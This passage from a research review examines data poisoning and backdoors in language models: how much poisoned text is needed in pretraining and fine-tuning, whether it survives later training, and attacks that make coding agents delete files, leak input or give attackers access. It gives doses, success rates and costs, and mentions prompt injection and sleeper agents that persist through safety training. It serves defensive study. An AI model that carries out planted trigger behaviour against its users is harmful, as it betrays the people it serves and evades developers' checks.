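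Rewriting therefore protects much better against backdoors that depend on an odd phrase than against false claims, because a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning. A comment that praises Alder Tea would quite likely still praise it after rewriting.

### What crawlers have already collected

Some opponents of AI companies now deliberately feed crawlers bad material, which lets researchers follow real text instead of simulated text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of a public service that generates faulty text and code, and of "tarpits", which trap crawlers in endless machine-made pages. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl captured such material 704 times from three sites, storing 564 distinct documents. It captured none from five other sites, one of which blocked AI crawlers and another of which had no record in the archive. The tools'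 developers ran all three sites with captured material, so the study offers little evidence about what happens when ordinary website owners use these tools.

Text that gets into the archive must still pass a training set's filters. Zhang and colleagues also searched part of FineWeb, a released training set made from Common Crawl. The part they searched holds more than 443 million documents, and 36 pages from one tarpit could have reached it. They found one of those pages, which is close to what they expected, because their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters passed 3% of the tarpit's archived pages. One page is too few to establish a rate, but it proves that a tarpit's text can reach a released training set, and it gives some reason to trust simulations of public filters.

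Those filters don't check whether text is true. Reviewers read 322 documents from the faulty-text service and found errors, such as invented facts or broken logic, in 68% of them. A public filter for code passed 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95% of ordinary source code. Someone would still have to upload the code to a public repository, because that filter's training set doesn't come from web pages. FineWeb's filters passed 13% of the service's prose, while those for C4, an older set, passed 50.8% and those for DCLM passed 0.1%. These prose filters rejected documents for their format, and genuine technical documentation often failed in the same way.

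With a spread that wide, the 0.13% for comments can't be applied to other developers, because it comes from one set of filters. The leading companies' filters could be far stricter or far looser. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists training data among the subjects on which companies are most opaque, so researchers can't run the same test on those companies' filters. The secrecy also has a modest advantage, because attackers can't test their text against private filters either.

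Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, also provide some evidence on how often people use comments to reach AI systems. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, for instructions aimed at AI systems that read a page while doing a task. They confirmed 12,075 cases on 9,676 pages. Site operators had placed about 80% of these, and only 220 came through comments and other user posts. The search relied on known phrases, so it would have missed a plain false claim of the kind that survives rewriting.

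### State media and departing publishers

By publishing openly, governments have put far more text into training data than any of these activists. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open multilingual training set, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

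Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the material. Waight and colleagues believe that the state has so far influenced models unintentionally, since it wrote the material to persuade people. The material is therefore hard to call data poisoning, though a government that wanted to poison models could use the same channels.

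In English the share is much smaller. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted state media in FineWeb, including editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC, and found that it fell from 0.36% of English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. The proportion of those state media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% to 93%. Part of that rise depends on the classification of American broadcasters such as Voice of America, which the source database moved to the controlled group in 2025, but an older classification still gives a rise from 33% to 82%. State media's share is higher in smaller languages, making up 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages in FineWeb's multilingual counterpart.

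The most recent jump in English, after mid-2024, happened mainly because independent publishers blocked crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found the same pattern across 3,668 news outlets, 34.2% of which disallowed OpenAI's training crawler. The figure was 55.4% among outlets rated high for factual reporting and 3.7% among those rated low. Moderators hinder an attacker when they delete planted comments, but newspapers that turn crawlers away can help one by keeping reliable text out of the training data. This loss probably matters more for false claims than for backdoors, because a false claim has to compete with accurate accounts of the same subject, whereas an obscure trigger has no competing text.

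## Pretraining experiments: how much poison is needed and whether it lasts

Poisoned text that gets into a training set is only a tiny part of it. To find out whether it changes a model's behaviour, researchers pretrain models with poison mixed into the data and compare them with models trained on clean data. Some studies then add the later training that a commercial model would get. These experiments take a lot of computing time, so the models are much smaller than commercial ones. The planted behaviour is usually harmless and easy to measure.

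### A fixed share of the data

The older assumption is that an attacker has to control a certain share of the training data, because clean data dilutes poison. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) made this assumption in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, the first test of whether pretraining poison survives the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Their attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, measured in tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read).

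The team pretrained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters (weights) on 100 billion tokens each. They tried four kinds of poison, each in separate models. One backdoor made the model write gibberish, another made it repeat private instructions from its prompt, and a third was supposed to stop it refusing harmful requests. The fourth kind of poison had no trigger and was meant to make the model favour one product over its rival or get a factual comparison wrong.

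They then fine-tuned every model on helpful and safe answers and on people's preferences. Three of the four effects were still measurable. Models with the gibberish backdoor wrote nonsense in response to up to 100% of triggered prompts, and wrote as well as clean models when the trigger was absent. In all but the smallest model, the prompt-leaking backdoor extracted more than a hand-written attack extracted from a clean model. The product and factual biases also lasted.

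Models given the safety backdoor's trigger were no less safe than unpoisoned ones, unlike the "sleeper agents" that Anthropic researchers had made by fine-tuning. This is only mildly reassuring, because the trigger still made the models produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspected that their models had trained too briefly to learn anything as complicated as a coherent harmful answer.

The standard for "lasting" was also low, since any measurable difference from a clean model counted. Only the gibberish backdoor came close to working every time, so the team used it to look for the lowest effective poisoning rate. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% still clearly worked, but 0.0001% did not.

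Zhang and colleagues argued that 0.1% was within an attacker's reach. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of their training data, and Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of its English articles, which together comes to nearly 0.3%. That argument has aged badly. Wikipedia is only 0.067% of the documents in the newer Dolma 3, and 6.5% of that is about 0.004%. (The older figure counts tokens and the newer one documents, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.)

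The experiment also couldn't test its assumption that the effect depends on poison's share of the training data rather than its amount. Every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% was always 100 million tokens of poison, and the results would have looked the same in either case.

### A count of 250

Souly and colleagues separated the two by giving larger models more data. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called "Chinchilla-optimal" after a 2022 study of how to allocate a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of the eight resulting combinations of model size and data, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training set. They repeated every run three times with different random starting conditions,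 for 72 models in all.

Souly and colleagues reused the gibberish backdoor because it can be measured on a pretrained model without fine-tuning. They measured perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A model gives every possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually follow have probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N), or one divided by their geometric average. A perplexity of 20 means that the text was as unpredictable to the model, on average, as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. They had each model continue 300 excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant that the text was noticeably degraded.

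The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, which is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. The last column of the table comes from charts that Anthropic, which took part in the study, published with its account of the results.

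| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Rise in perplexity by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 400 to 500 |

The smallest model in the table, with 600 million parameters, showed the weakest effect, although poison made up a share of its data more than 20 times larger than the largest model's. If clean data diluted the poison, the largest model should have shown the weakest effect. The smallest model also learned more slowly. In Anthropic's charts, it began producing gibberish after reading roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models needed roughly 100 to 125. Larger models generally learn more from each example, which may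 offset any dilution. With 500 poisoned documents, the results for the four model sizes were hard to tell apart.

### Other ways of mixing the poison

The experiments above tested only one behaviour, with the poisoned documents scattered at random. To vary both without full training runs, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. They resumed training from the halfway point and planted a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. This is harder than producing gibberish in one respect, because the model must still write sensibly after the trigger.

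Here the share of poison ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned texts the model had read. How densely the team packed them into each training batch mattered a little. Training adjusts the model's weights after each batch, and when a batch contained many poisoned texts, the model needed more of them in total. The team guesses that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn a backdoor. An outsider's documents would rarely land in the same batch, so this wouldn't hinder a real attack.

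When the poison arrived in training made little difference. The team took snapshots of the model after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches, and trained each one on batches that were entirely poisoned. Four such batches were enough for a high success rate in every case. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 texts, so that is about 4,100 poisoned texts, far more than 250. The team found that packing poisoned texts together was inefficient, so the number needed isn't fixed at 250 even within this paper. The paper claims more generally that the number barely changes as the training set grows, and the team found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

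### Decay under clean training

Once the German backdoor was working almost every time, Souly and colleagues kept training the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly. In one run it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size takes several times as much training as the one before. The speed of the decline also depended on how the team had spread the poison, but they had tried only three arrangements and weren't confident about drawing a rule from them.

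Training aimed at the behaviour was much more effective. The team treated German as a stand-in for harmful answers and fine-tuned the poisoned model to reply in English even to German questions. After 250 adjustments, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero. But this test was unusually favourable to the defender because the training directly opposed the backdoor. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose training to match it. Ordinary safety training still discourages harmful answers in general, which may be why only the safety backdoor disappeared in the 2024 experiment.

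The authors acknowledge that they haven't shown a complete attack. They planted simple behaviours, didn't put the models through realistic post-training, and tested models only up to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main problem is getting any chosen text into the training set, not producing enough documents, and that someone who could guarantee a place for one web page could make the page longer. That is plausible, but it assumes that one long document affects a model as much as many short ones, and the experiments on batches give some reason to doubt that.

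### A backdoor that acts

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour than producing gibberish. They poisoned models during pretraining, then trained them as agents that work at a computer's command line, where typed instructions run programs and change files. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that would let the attacker run any program on the user's machine.

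The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were poisoned. Pretraining the largest model took four and a half days on 16 high-end processors. They then used only clean data to fine-tune the models on more than 140,000 examples of command-line work, general conversation and safe answers, followed by preference training for safety and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. This process is much closer to a commercial developer's than those in the earlier studies.

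The team tested two triggers. The rare trigger is an odd string of characters that the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The ordinary trigger is text that the intended victim's requests would already contain, so the attacker doesn't need to plant it. For each trigger, the team gave the finished agents about 1,000 prompts, 32 times each. The main success rate they report is the share of prompts that produced the harmful command in at least one of the 32 attempts.

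| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, any of 32 attempts | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

The figures are averages of three training runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets. The same recipe gave one 1.7-billion-parameter model a success rate of 24.4% and another 83.5%, so an attacker with only one chance at a company's training run could not be sure how well the attack would work.

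Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the command, arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This hardly matters for the ordinary trigger, which worked on the largest agent about half the time anyway, but it matters more for the rare trigger. If every attempt had an independent chance of about 1.8%, roughly 40% of prompts should have produced the command at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so the successes were concentrated in a small group of prompts. An attacker would therefore need many different situations, and repeating the same one would help less than one would expect from the headline figure.

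### What clean post-training did

The backdoor was often weakest before post-training began. In the largest models, success with the ordinary trigger averaged 30.2% after pretraining, with individual runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%, and rose to 92.0% after clean fine-tuning. Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed the figure by about one percentage point each, so post-training did not remove the backdoor. The pretrained models hadn't yet learned to behave as agents, which limited how much of the planted behaviour they could show. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore have missed the problem.

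With the rare trigger, reinforcement learning seemed to weaken the backdoor slightly, from 13.8% to 10.5%. But *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) found that clean reinforcement learning can strengthen a dormant backdoor, though in that study the poison went in during fine-tuning.

Normal tests did not reveal the poisoning. On standard benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. After all the training, the poisoned agents chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent. The finished poisoned agents almost never produced the harmful command on ordinary prompts without a trigger, and clean models never produced it, even with a trigger.

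However, these agents were weak. They matched the reference command exactly on about 12% of test tasks, and each task took a single step. The planted behaviour was also one fixed command. Hu and colleagues say they haven't shown that an attacker could plant adaptable behaviour, such as writing security flaws to suit each program, as in Banerjee and Aarne's imagined 2028 scenario. The kind of document also mattered a great deal. A second style of poison, at the same 0.1%, achieved only 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and nothing measurable with the rare one.

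### How far 250 documents would go

At about 200 tokens per document, 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is roughly 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times the 250 used in the gibberish study. Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts, mostly in single runs because of the cost. The table compares their largest model with the largest from the gibberish study.

| Experiment | Poisoned documents | Poison tokens | Share of data | Result |
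|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, 13 billion parameters | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Worked reliably |
| Harmful command, ordinary trigger, 4 billion | 250 | about 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0.0% |
| Harmful command, rare trigger, 4 billion | 2,500 | about 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| Harmful command, rare trigger, 4 billion | 50,000 | about 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Harmful command, rare trigger, 4 billion | about 500,000 | about 100 million | 0.1% | 10.5% |
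| Harmful command, ordinary trigger, 4 billion | about 500,000 | about 100 million | 0.1% | 92.7% |

The percentages again count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. All five runs with 250 documents, across the three model sizes, scored 0.0%. Comparing them with the gibberish attack is a little unfair, because the gibberish documents were about eight times as long. The run with 2,500 documents is a better match, since it contained slightly more poison than the 420,000 tokens that had reliably produced gibberish. It scored 1.4%, or 0.07% on a single attempt.

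The model produced the command on those tasks 1.4% of the time with the trigger and never without it, so some trace of the 2,500 documents survived all of post-training. But a run with 20 times as many documents scored lower, at 0.8%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise in single runs. I'd read both rates as slightly above zero.

Measured by the number of poisoned tokens, the 2024 and 2025 gibberish experiments agree rather well. The lowest rate that clearly worked for Zhang and colleagues was 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, or a million tokens, while 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens, did not work. For Souly and colleagues, 420,000 tokens (250 documents) worked and 168,000 (100 documents) did not. The threshold for gibberish is therefore probably a few hundred thousand tokens. Reliable harmful actions took roughly 200 times as much, so the 250-document figure doesn't show how much poison they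 require.

It is unclear how that larger figure would grow for a commercial model. The main runs all used 100 billion tokens, so, like the 2024 experiment, they can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data. If the number matters, 500,000 documents might be enough for a training set of any size. If the share matters, a set of ten trillion tokens would need 50 million. A well-funded group with a text generator and a lot of web domains could plausibly produce 500,000 documents, but an attack using 50 million would be difficult to hide.

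### False claims without a trigger

Comments on web pages are much shorter than any of these documents, and Graf and colleagues trained models to test whether such text has any effect. They used three pairs of rival companies (car makers, aircraft makers and vaccine makers) and planted a preference for one company in each pair. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, with poison making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. The score was how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer that praised the favoured company than to the same answer with the names swapped. A score of 50% means no preference, and clean models scored between 51% and 57%.

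A poisoning rate of 0.1% raised the pretrained models' scores by about 19 to 21 points at every model size. At lower rates, the larger models seemed more susceptible. A rate of 0.001% raised the score by 3.0 points at 65 million parameters and by 11.2 points at 1.3 billion.

Most of that difference disappears if one counts tokens of poison instead of percentages, because the larger models were trained on more data. At 0.01%, the 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 260,000 tokens of poison and moved 9.5 points. At 0.001%, a 709-million-parameter model was trained on about 284,000 and moved 11.1 points. At ten times those rates, the two moved 18.6 and 17.6 points. The paper doesn't make this comparison, but the comparison independently supports Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of poison matters more than its share, and extends it to a behaviour with no trigger.

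Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of the preference, and removed more from larger models. At 0.1%, the smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, or 40%. The 709-million-parameter model kept 0.9 of 20.7 and the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0, both under 15%. When the planted text looked most like an ordinary comment, the largest model kept no measurable preference.

These results suggest that 250 comments would do very little. At around 50 tokens each, they contain about 12,500 tokens, half the smallest dose in the experiment. That smallest dose moved a tiny model by 3.0 points before fine-tuning and 1.8 after. The smallest dose for the largest model, which would shift it by 2.3 points after fine-tuning, is equivalent to about 10,000 comments in the training set. About 4% of comments got through the Dolma 3 pipeline in simulation, so an attacker would have to post roughly 260,000.

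Subtle effects could still matter in fields like medicine, where people act on the answers. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, when Alber and colleagues made medical misinformation 0.001% of a model's training data, harmful completions rose by 4.8% while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same.

### Whether larger models are safer

Two of the studies that followed poison through later training seem to disagree about the effect of model size, though their experiments differ in almost every respect. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, and they expect commercial models to be at least as badly affected. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect.

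| | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.6 to 4 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion |
| Planted behaviour | A harmful command after a trigger | A preference between companies, with no trigger |
| Training tokens | 100 billion at every size | 2.6 to 52 billion, rising with size |
| Poison at a rate of 0.1% | 100 million tokens at every size | 2.6 to 52 million tokens, rising with size |
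| Later training | Fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning only |
| Measure | Whether the command appears in any of 32 attempts | Which of two answers the model finds more probable |

The trigger is the most likely explanation for the two teams' different results. Clean fine-tuning data almost never contains an attacker's trigger, so nothing in it contradicts the backdoor, and a larger model may simply be better at remembering a rare association. A planted preference for one company over another doesn't depend on a trigger. Fine-tuning changes how a model answers questions in general, including requests to compare two products, so it can weaken the preference, and a larger model may learn those changes more thoroughly too. If so, both teams are right about the behaviours they studied, but neither tested this explanation by planting both kinds of behaviour in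 the same models.

The measures differ too. Graf and colleagues report how much of an effect survives fine-tuning, which requires a reliable measurement beforehand. No such measurement was available for the agents, because most of their backdoors appeared only after fine-tuning had taught them the format. A small model might also fail to produce the harmful command just because it is bad at writing commands, whereas any model can assign a higher probability to one of two sentences.

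The amount of poison can't explain the disagreement. In the experiment on company preferences, the larger models were trained on up to 20 times as much poison as the smallest, yet retained less of the planted behaviour.

The amount of training relative to model size may also explain some of the apparent effect of size. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured the damage that poison did to models' predictions of clean text, and found that sensitivity depended on both model size and how far training had progressed. Every agent model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so the smallest had about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest had 25.

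A few of the extra runs by Hu and colleagues make the steady rise in the main results look less secure. In these runs, the two smaller models had training sets in proportion to their size, with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger. The success rates were 0.6% for the smallest model and 20.8% for the next, compared with 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model with the same number of poisoned documents. The 20.8% is also about five times the average for models of the same size trained for longer with ten times as much poison. These are single runs, however, and luck could account for the whole pattern.

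The evidence for the decline is no stronger. It rests on 20 test comparisons for each pair of companies, so a gap of a point or two between large models means little. The largest model also kept more than the second largest. The two studies overlap only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. In the 2024 experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked their prompts more readily, but they found no clear pattern for the other attacks.

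There is decent evidence that larger models are no less vulnerable to triggered backdoors, and weaker evidence that they are more vulnerable. For false claims without a trigger, the only trend comes from models too small for us to infer much about commercial ones. Commercial developers also often train on high-quality data between pretraining and fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues left out this stage, and its effect on poison is unknown.

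Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers could get better evidence by planting harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several rates, and checking which were still there at the end. *Gaperon* (2025) reports a similar experiment by the developers of a family of open French and English models, who planted triggers that switch the model's language in versions with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The triggers worked in more than 89% of tests on the smallest model and more than 98% on the other two.

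## Fine-tuning experiments: poisoned post-training data and altered model files

Poison in pretraining data is mixed with billions of unrelated documents. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, so an attacker may need only dozens of poisoned examples. Getting access is the main difficulty, except with open-weight models, which anyone can retrain and republish.

### Who can reach this stage

Developers often buy fine-tuning examples from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues say that an adversary could infiltrate those contractors, but that researchers have studied this route less than the poisoning of public web pages. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds of poisoning through comments, but there is little basis for a similar estimate for contractors.

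ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, an account of the software company's own experiments on AI agents, suggests that an attacker could contribute poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers trust. Developers also record a capable agent at work and train other models on the recordings. An attacker who controls a web page that the agent visits could trick it into a harmful action, which would then become a training example even though the attacker had no direct access to the dataset.

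Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface without giving them the weights. The customer chooses all the training examples, subject to the company's checks, but fine-tuning changes only the customer's own copy. To harm anyone else, the customer would have to build a product on that copy and persuade people to use it.

People who republish open-weight models have the most freedom. They control the data, the training method and the finished file, and no developer reviews their work, though they start with no users.

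### Dozens of bad examples among thousands of good ones

Souly and colleagues tested whether their pretraining result, that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, also holds for fine-tuning. They tried to plant a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chatbot from Meta with 8 billion parameters, that would make it answer harmful requests it normally refuses. They mixed different numbers of poisoned examples with 1,000 to 100,000 harmless ones and repeated each combination five times.

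The number of poisoned examples again mattered most. A given number worked about as well among 100,000 harmless examples as among 1,000, so a company can't count on diluting one bad contractor's work by buying more data from honest ones, at least within that range. Without the trigger, the altered models still refused harmful requests, and they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as models fine-tuned on clean data.

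The team found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface, so a customer can plant a backdoor without seeing the weights. But GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the result doesn't show how well companies now check the examples customers submit.

This backdoor was also fairly easy to plant. The chatbot could already write harmful answers, so the poison only had to remove the restraint that safety training had added. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, cites a 2025 experiment in which about 20 poisoned samples among 450,000 were also enough to plant a working backdoor in a code model. Neither count includes the work of getting hired as a contractor or getting the bad examples past reviewers.

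Fine-tuning is much cheaper than pretraining, so researchers can test larger models. In *Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Dillon Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used poisoned data to remove safeguards, introduce political bias or plant a backdoor, and concluded that larger models are more susceptible.

Souly and colleagues think their pretraining results also suggest that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning, because they would have to be to offset any dilution of the poison by the extra clean text they train on. But clean text hardly diluted the poison in their fine-tuning runs, so Bowen's direct comparison across 24 models is better evidence.

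### Poisoning two stages at once

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during fine-tuning lasts through preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer. They also tested what happens if an attacker poisons both stages.

The experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. The fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those 4,500 examples (2%) made a model answer more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

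Clean preference training then reduced the success rate to nearly zero in all four models, whereas it had barely affected the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining.

The result changed when the team also poisoned the preference data, by swapping the preferred and rejected answers wherever the trigger appeared. They tried two common kinds of preference training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the pairs of answers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the chatbot to earn high scores from it.

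| Poisoned data | Result after DPO | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning examples only | Near zero | Near zero |
| Preference pairs only | 100% success, but only once 2% of pairs were poisoned | No meaningful success, even with 5% of pairs poisoned |
| Both | Near 100% with 0.5% of refusals and at most 1% of pairs poisoned | The backdoor returned with 2% of refusals and 5% of pairs poisoned |

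The PPO result is more worrying for developers because a company that tested its two data suppliers separately would find that neither could plant a working backdoor, and would wrongly conclude that its model was safe. Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion". However, the attacker must be able to poison both datasets, and in these tests one attacker used the same trigger in each.

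Sanderson and colleagues also report that with DPO, splitting a fixed amount of poison between the stages works better than putting it all in one. They compared 0.5% of refusals plus 1% of preference pairs with 1.5% of preference pairs alone. These are percentages of different datasets, and 0.5% of the refusals is only about 22 examples, so the two attacks didn't use the same number of examples. The comparison still shows that a little early poison helps, but not how best to use a fixed number of bad examples.

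According to the paper, clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. That may be right, but the two-stage attacks can't prove it. Their preference data was poisoned from the start, so the bad pairs may have stopped the backdoor from fading. A better test would be to finish clean preference training first, then see whether a tiny amount of poison produces the behaviour faster than it does in a model that never had the backdoor.

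The effect of clean training also depends on its purpose. The preference data came from a collection meant to make chatbots harmless, and the planted behaviour was answering harmful requests, so every clean pair pushed against it. Even this kind of training can fail to remove a backdoor. The backdoors in Anthropic's "sleeper agents" persisted through safety training, especially in larger models.

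### Coding agents that obey someone else

Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog (12 November 2026), that poisoned datasets and altered model files could make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of them also co-wrote *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a paper that measures an attack of this kind.

In this attack, someone fine-tunes an open-weight model on partly poisoned data and publishes it as an improved version. When an agent running this model encounters the attacker's trigger during ordinary work, for example in a file it has opened, it issues a command that deletes the user's files, leaks what the user types or gives the attacker access to the machine. The researchers tested all three actions on Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on ordinary computers.

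The researchers started with about 2,400 recordings of correctly solved coding tasks and added about 600 or 1,200 poisoned ones (25% or 50% of the original number). With both amounts, the attack succeeded between 85.9% and 100% of the time on new tasks of the same kind as the training tasks. The researchers then placed the trigger in five widely used public code repositories that the models hadn't trained on. In these repositories, the attack succeeded between 32.7% and 63.4% of the time with 600 poisoned recordings, and between 84.1% and 94.8% with 1,200. In a smaller test with one of the three commands, the attack never worked in these repositories with 240 or fewer poisoned recordings.

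That is far more than the dozens of examples that can make a chatbot drop its refusals. This may be partly because the chatbot studies tested models on new questions of the same kind as the training questions, where a backdoor works more easily. The agent also had to learn a new action rather than stop refusing. The amount of clean data stayed fixed, as in some of the pretraining experiments, so the results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data. The 9-billion-parameter model wasn't consistently easier to poison than the smaller one, but two models are too few to count against Bowen's finding.

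The high poison rates would make it hard for a contractor to hide the attack, since a reviewer would almost certainly notice hundreds of recordings in which an agent attacks its own user. Someone who republishes a model does not have this problem, because nobody else sees the training data.

Users might still avoid the altered model if it performed worse. Poisoned fine-tuning did make both models worse, so the team followed it with a short round of reinforcement learning on clean coding tasks. The table gives average scores on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix real faults in published software.

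| Model and benchmark | Original | After poisoned fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| 4 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| 9 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| 9 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |

Syros and colleagues say that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the lost performance, and that the altered models can outperform the original. The smaller model beat the original on one benchmark. The larger model recovered almost nothing by these averages, and came close to the original on SWE-bench only when the tasks on which it ran out of time were excluded, though a user waiting for the agent to finish would count those as failures. An attacker could therefore advertise the smaller model as a real improvement at command-line work,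 but would find it harder to make a similar case for the larger one.

Reinforcement learning barely changed the backdoor's success rate, which went from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger. Sanderson and colleagues saw clean preference training switch a backdoor off, but that training penalised the harmful answers the backdoor was supposed to produce, while the coding tasks used here did nothing to discourage the planted command. The reinforcement learning was also very short, at 12 adjustments for the smaller model and 22 for the larger, and longer training might have more effect.

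Once the model is public, the attacker can't choose who downloads it or which program they run it in. The team had prepared the poisoned recordings with Anthropic's Claude Code, and the backdoor worked less well in other programs. Average success across the test repositories fell from 97.0% in Claude Code to 37.3% in OpenAI's Codex for the smaller model, and from 91.0% to 63.0% for the larger. The team also restricted the backdoor to one program. It then worked there 62.8% of the time in the smaller model and 95.0% in the larger, and never worked in a different program, even when the trigger was present. This restriction reduces the number of victims, but it also prevents testers who use a different program from detecting the backdoor.

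The backdoor worked in unfamiliar repositories only if the model mentioned the trigger in its written reasoning, where a monitor could detect it. Syros and colleagues think later attacks may be able to avoid this weakness.

### The hundred-dollar backdoor

The poisoned fine-tuning in *Kerkoporta* ran on a single high-end processor and the reinforcement learning on four, which is well within reach of a small company or a determined individual renting computers online. In a demonstration of a simpler attack in July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear planted a backdoor in an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100, as Priyadarshini (2026) reported in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) describes Paxton-Fear as a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and an advocate for the security company Semgrep.

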